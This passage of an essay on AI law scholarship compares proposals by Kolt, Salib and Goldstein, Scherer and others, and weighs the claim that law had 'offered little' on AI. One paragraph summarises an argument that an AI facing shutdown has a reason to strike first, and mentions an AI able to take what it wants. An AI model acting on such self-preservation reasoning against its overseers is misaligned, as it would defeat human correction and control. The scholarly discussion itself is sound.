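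Language models make the idea more practical than it looked to Russell and colleagues in 2015, because they can read a statute and often apply it sensibly. O'Keefe and his co-authors would also let the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The European Parliament's electronic persons, by contrast, would have had to pay for damage they caused. An agent with no money can't pay a fine, so the duty matters mainly as a standard for the people who design and use the agent.

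Kolt returned to Vladeck's question about HAL and agency in "Governing AI Agents", which he first circulated in 2024 and revised in 2025. He uses agency law and economics to explain why agents go wrong. An agent often knows more than the person it works for, has to use its own judgment, and may not be loyal. Employers usually respond with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. These methods work less well on software, which doesn't need a salary and may act too fast for anyone to supervise.

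In "AI Rights for Human Safety", also first circulated in 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AIs whose goals conflict with people's the right to make contracts, own property and sue. If people can switch off such an AI whenever they like, it has a reason to strike first, and people who know this have a reason to switch it off before it can. The rights are meant to let both sides gain more from trading than from fighting. The Parliament had considered legal status as a way to compensate victims, whereas Salib and Goldstein propose it as a way to prevent conflict. The argument is weakest for an AI powerful enough to take whatever it wanted without trading.

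### Had legal scholarship "offered little"?

Although Arbel and colleagues complained that legal scholarship had "offered little" on regulating AI as a technology, their footnotes show some debt to the earlier articles. They cite Tutt repeatedly in support of licensing and pre-release review, and list his article among the best existing work of its kind. They cite Vladeck for strict liability, as part of what they call a "rich existing literature" on liability for AI. Calo appears only as co-author of a 2021 article on automated government, and Scherer does not appear at all. When they compare their principles with the "early theoretical literature" on comprehensive AI regulation, they mean Kolt and Simon Chesterman, who were writing at about the same time.

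Kolt cites Scherer for the point that victims may struggle to show who is responsible for harm. He also cites Calo's 2017 essay, with which he disagrees, as an example of a legal scholar playing down the largest risks.

For the others, similarity doesn't prove influence. Weil's strict liability proposal resembles Vladeck's and Scherer's, but he could have reached it from the old law on blasting. The evidence that an early proposal directly shaped a later one is strongest for Tutt's influence on Arbel and colleagues.

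"Offered little" is too harsh as a statement about ideas. Scherer had proposed a regulator for AI in general eight years earlier, with rules for testing systems before release. In 2016 he had also discussed the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goals match people's, and made alignment a possible standard for certification. Arbel and colleagues describe their later article as among the first in legal scholarship to address that problem.

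The claim is fairer as a description of how much lawyers had written and who paid attention to it. Only a few articles had dealt with AI as a whole, and most of the people advising Congress in 2023 came from AI companies and computer science.

Reading Scherer would have helped Arbel and colleagues with one practical problem, defining AI. The federal definition they quote covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human purposes, and is broad enough to include a spam filter. They would adjust the requirements to suit each system, but they don't say who would decide which systems need a licence at all. Scherer had divided that job between his agency and Congress.
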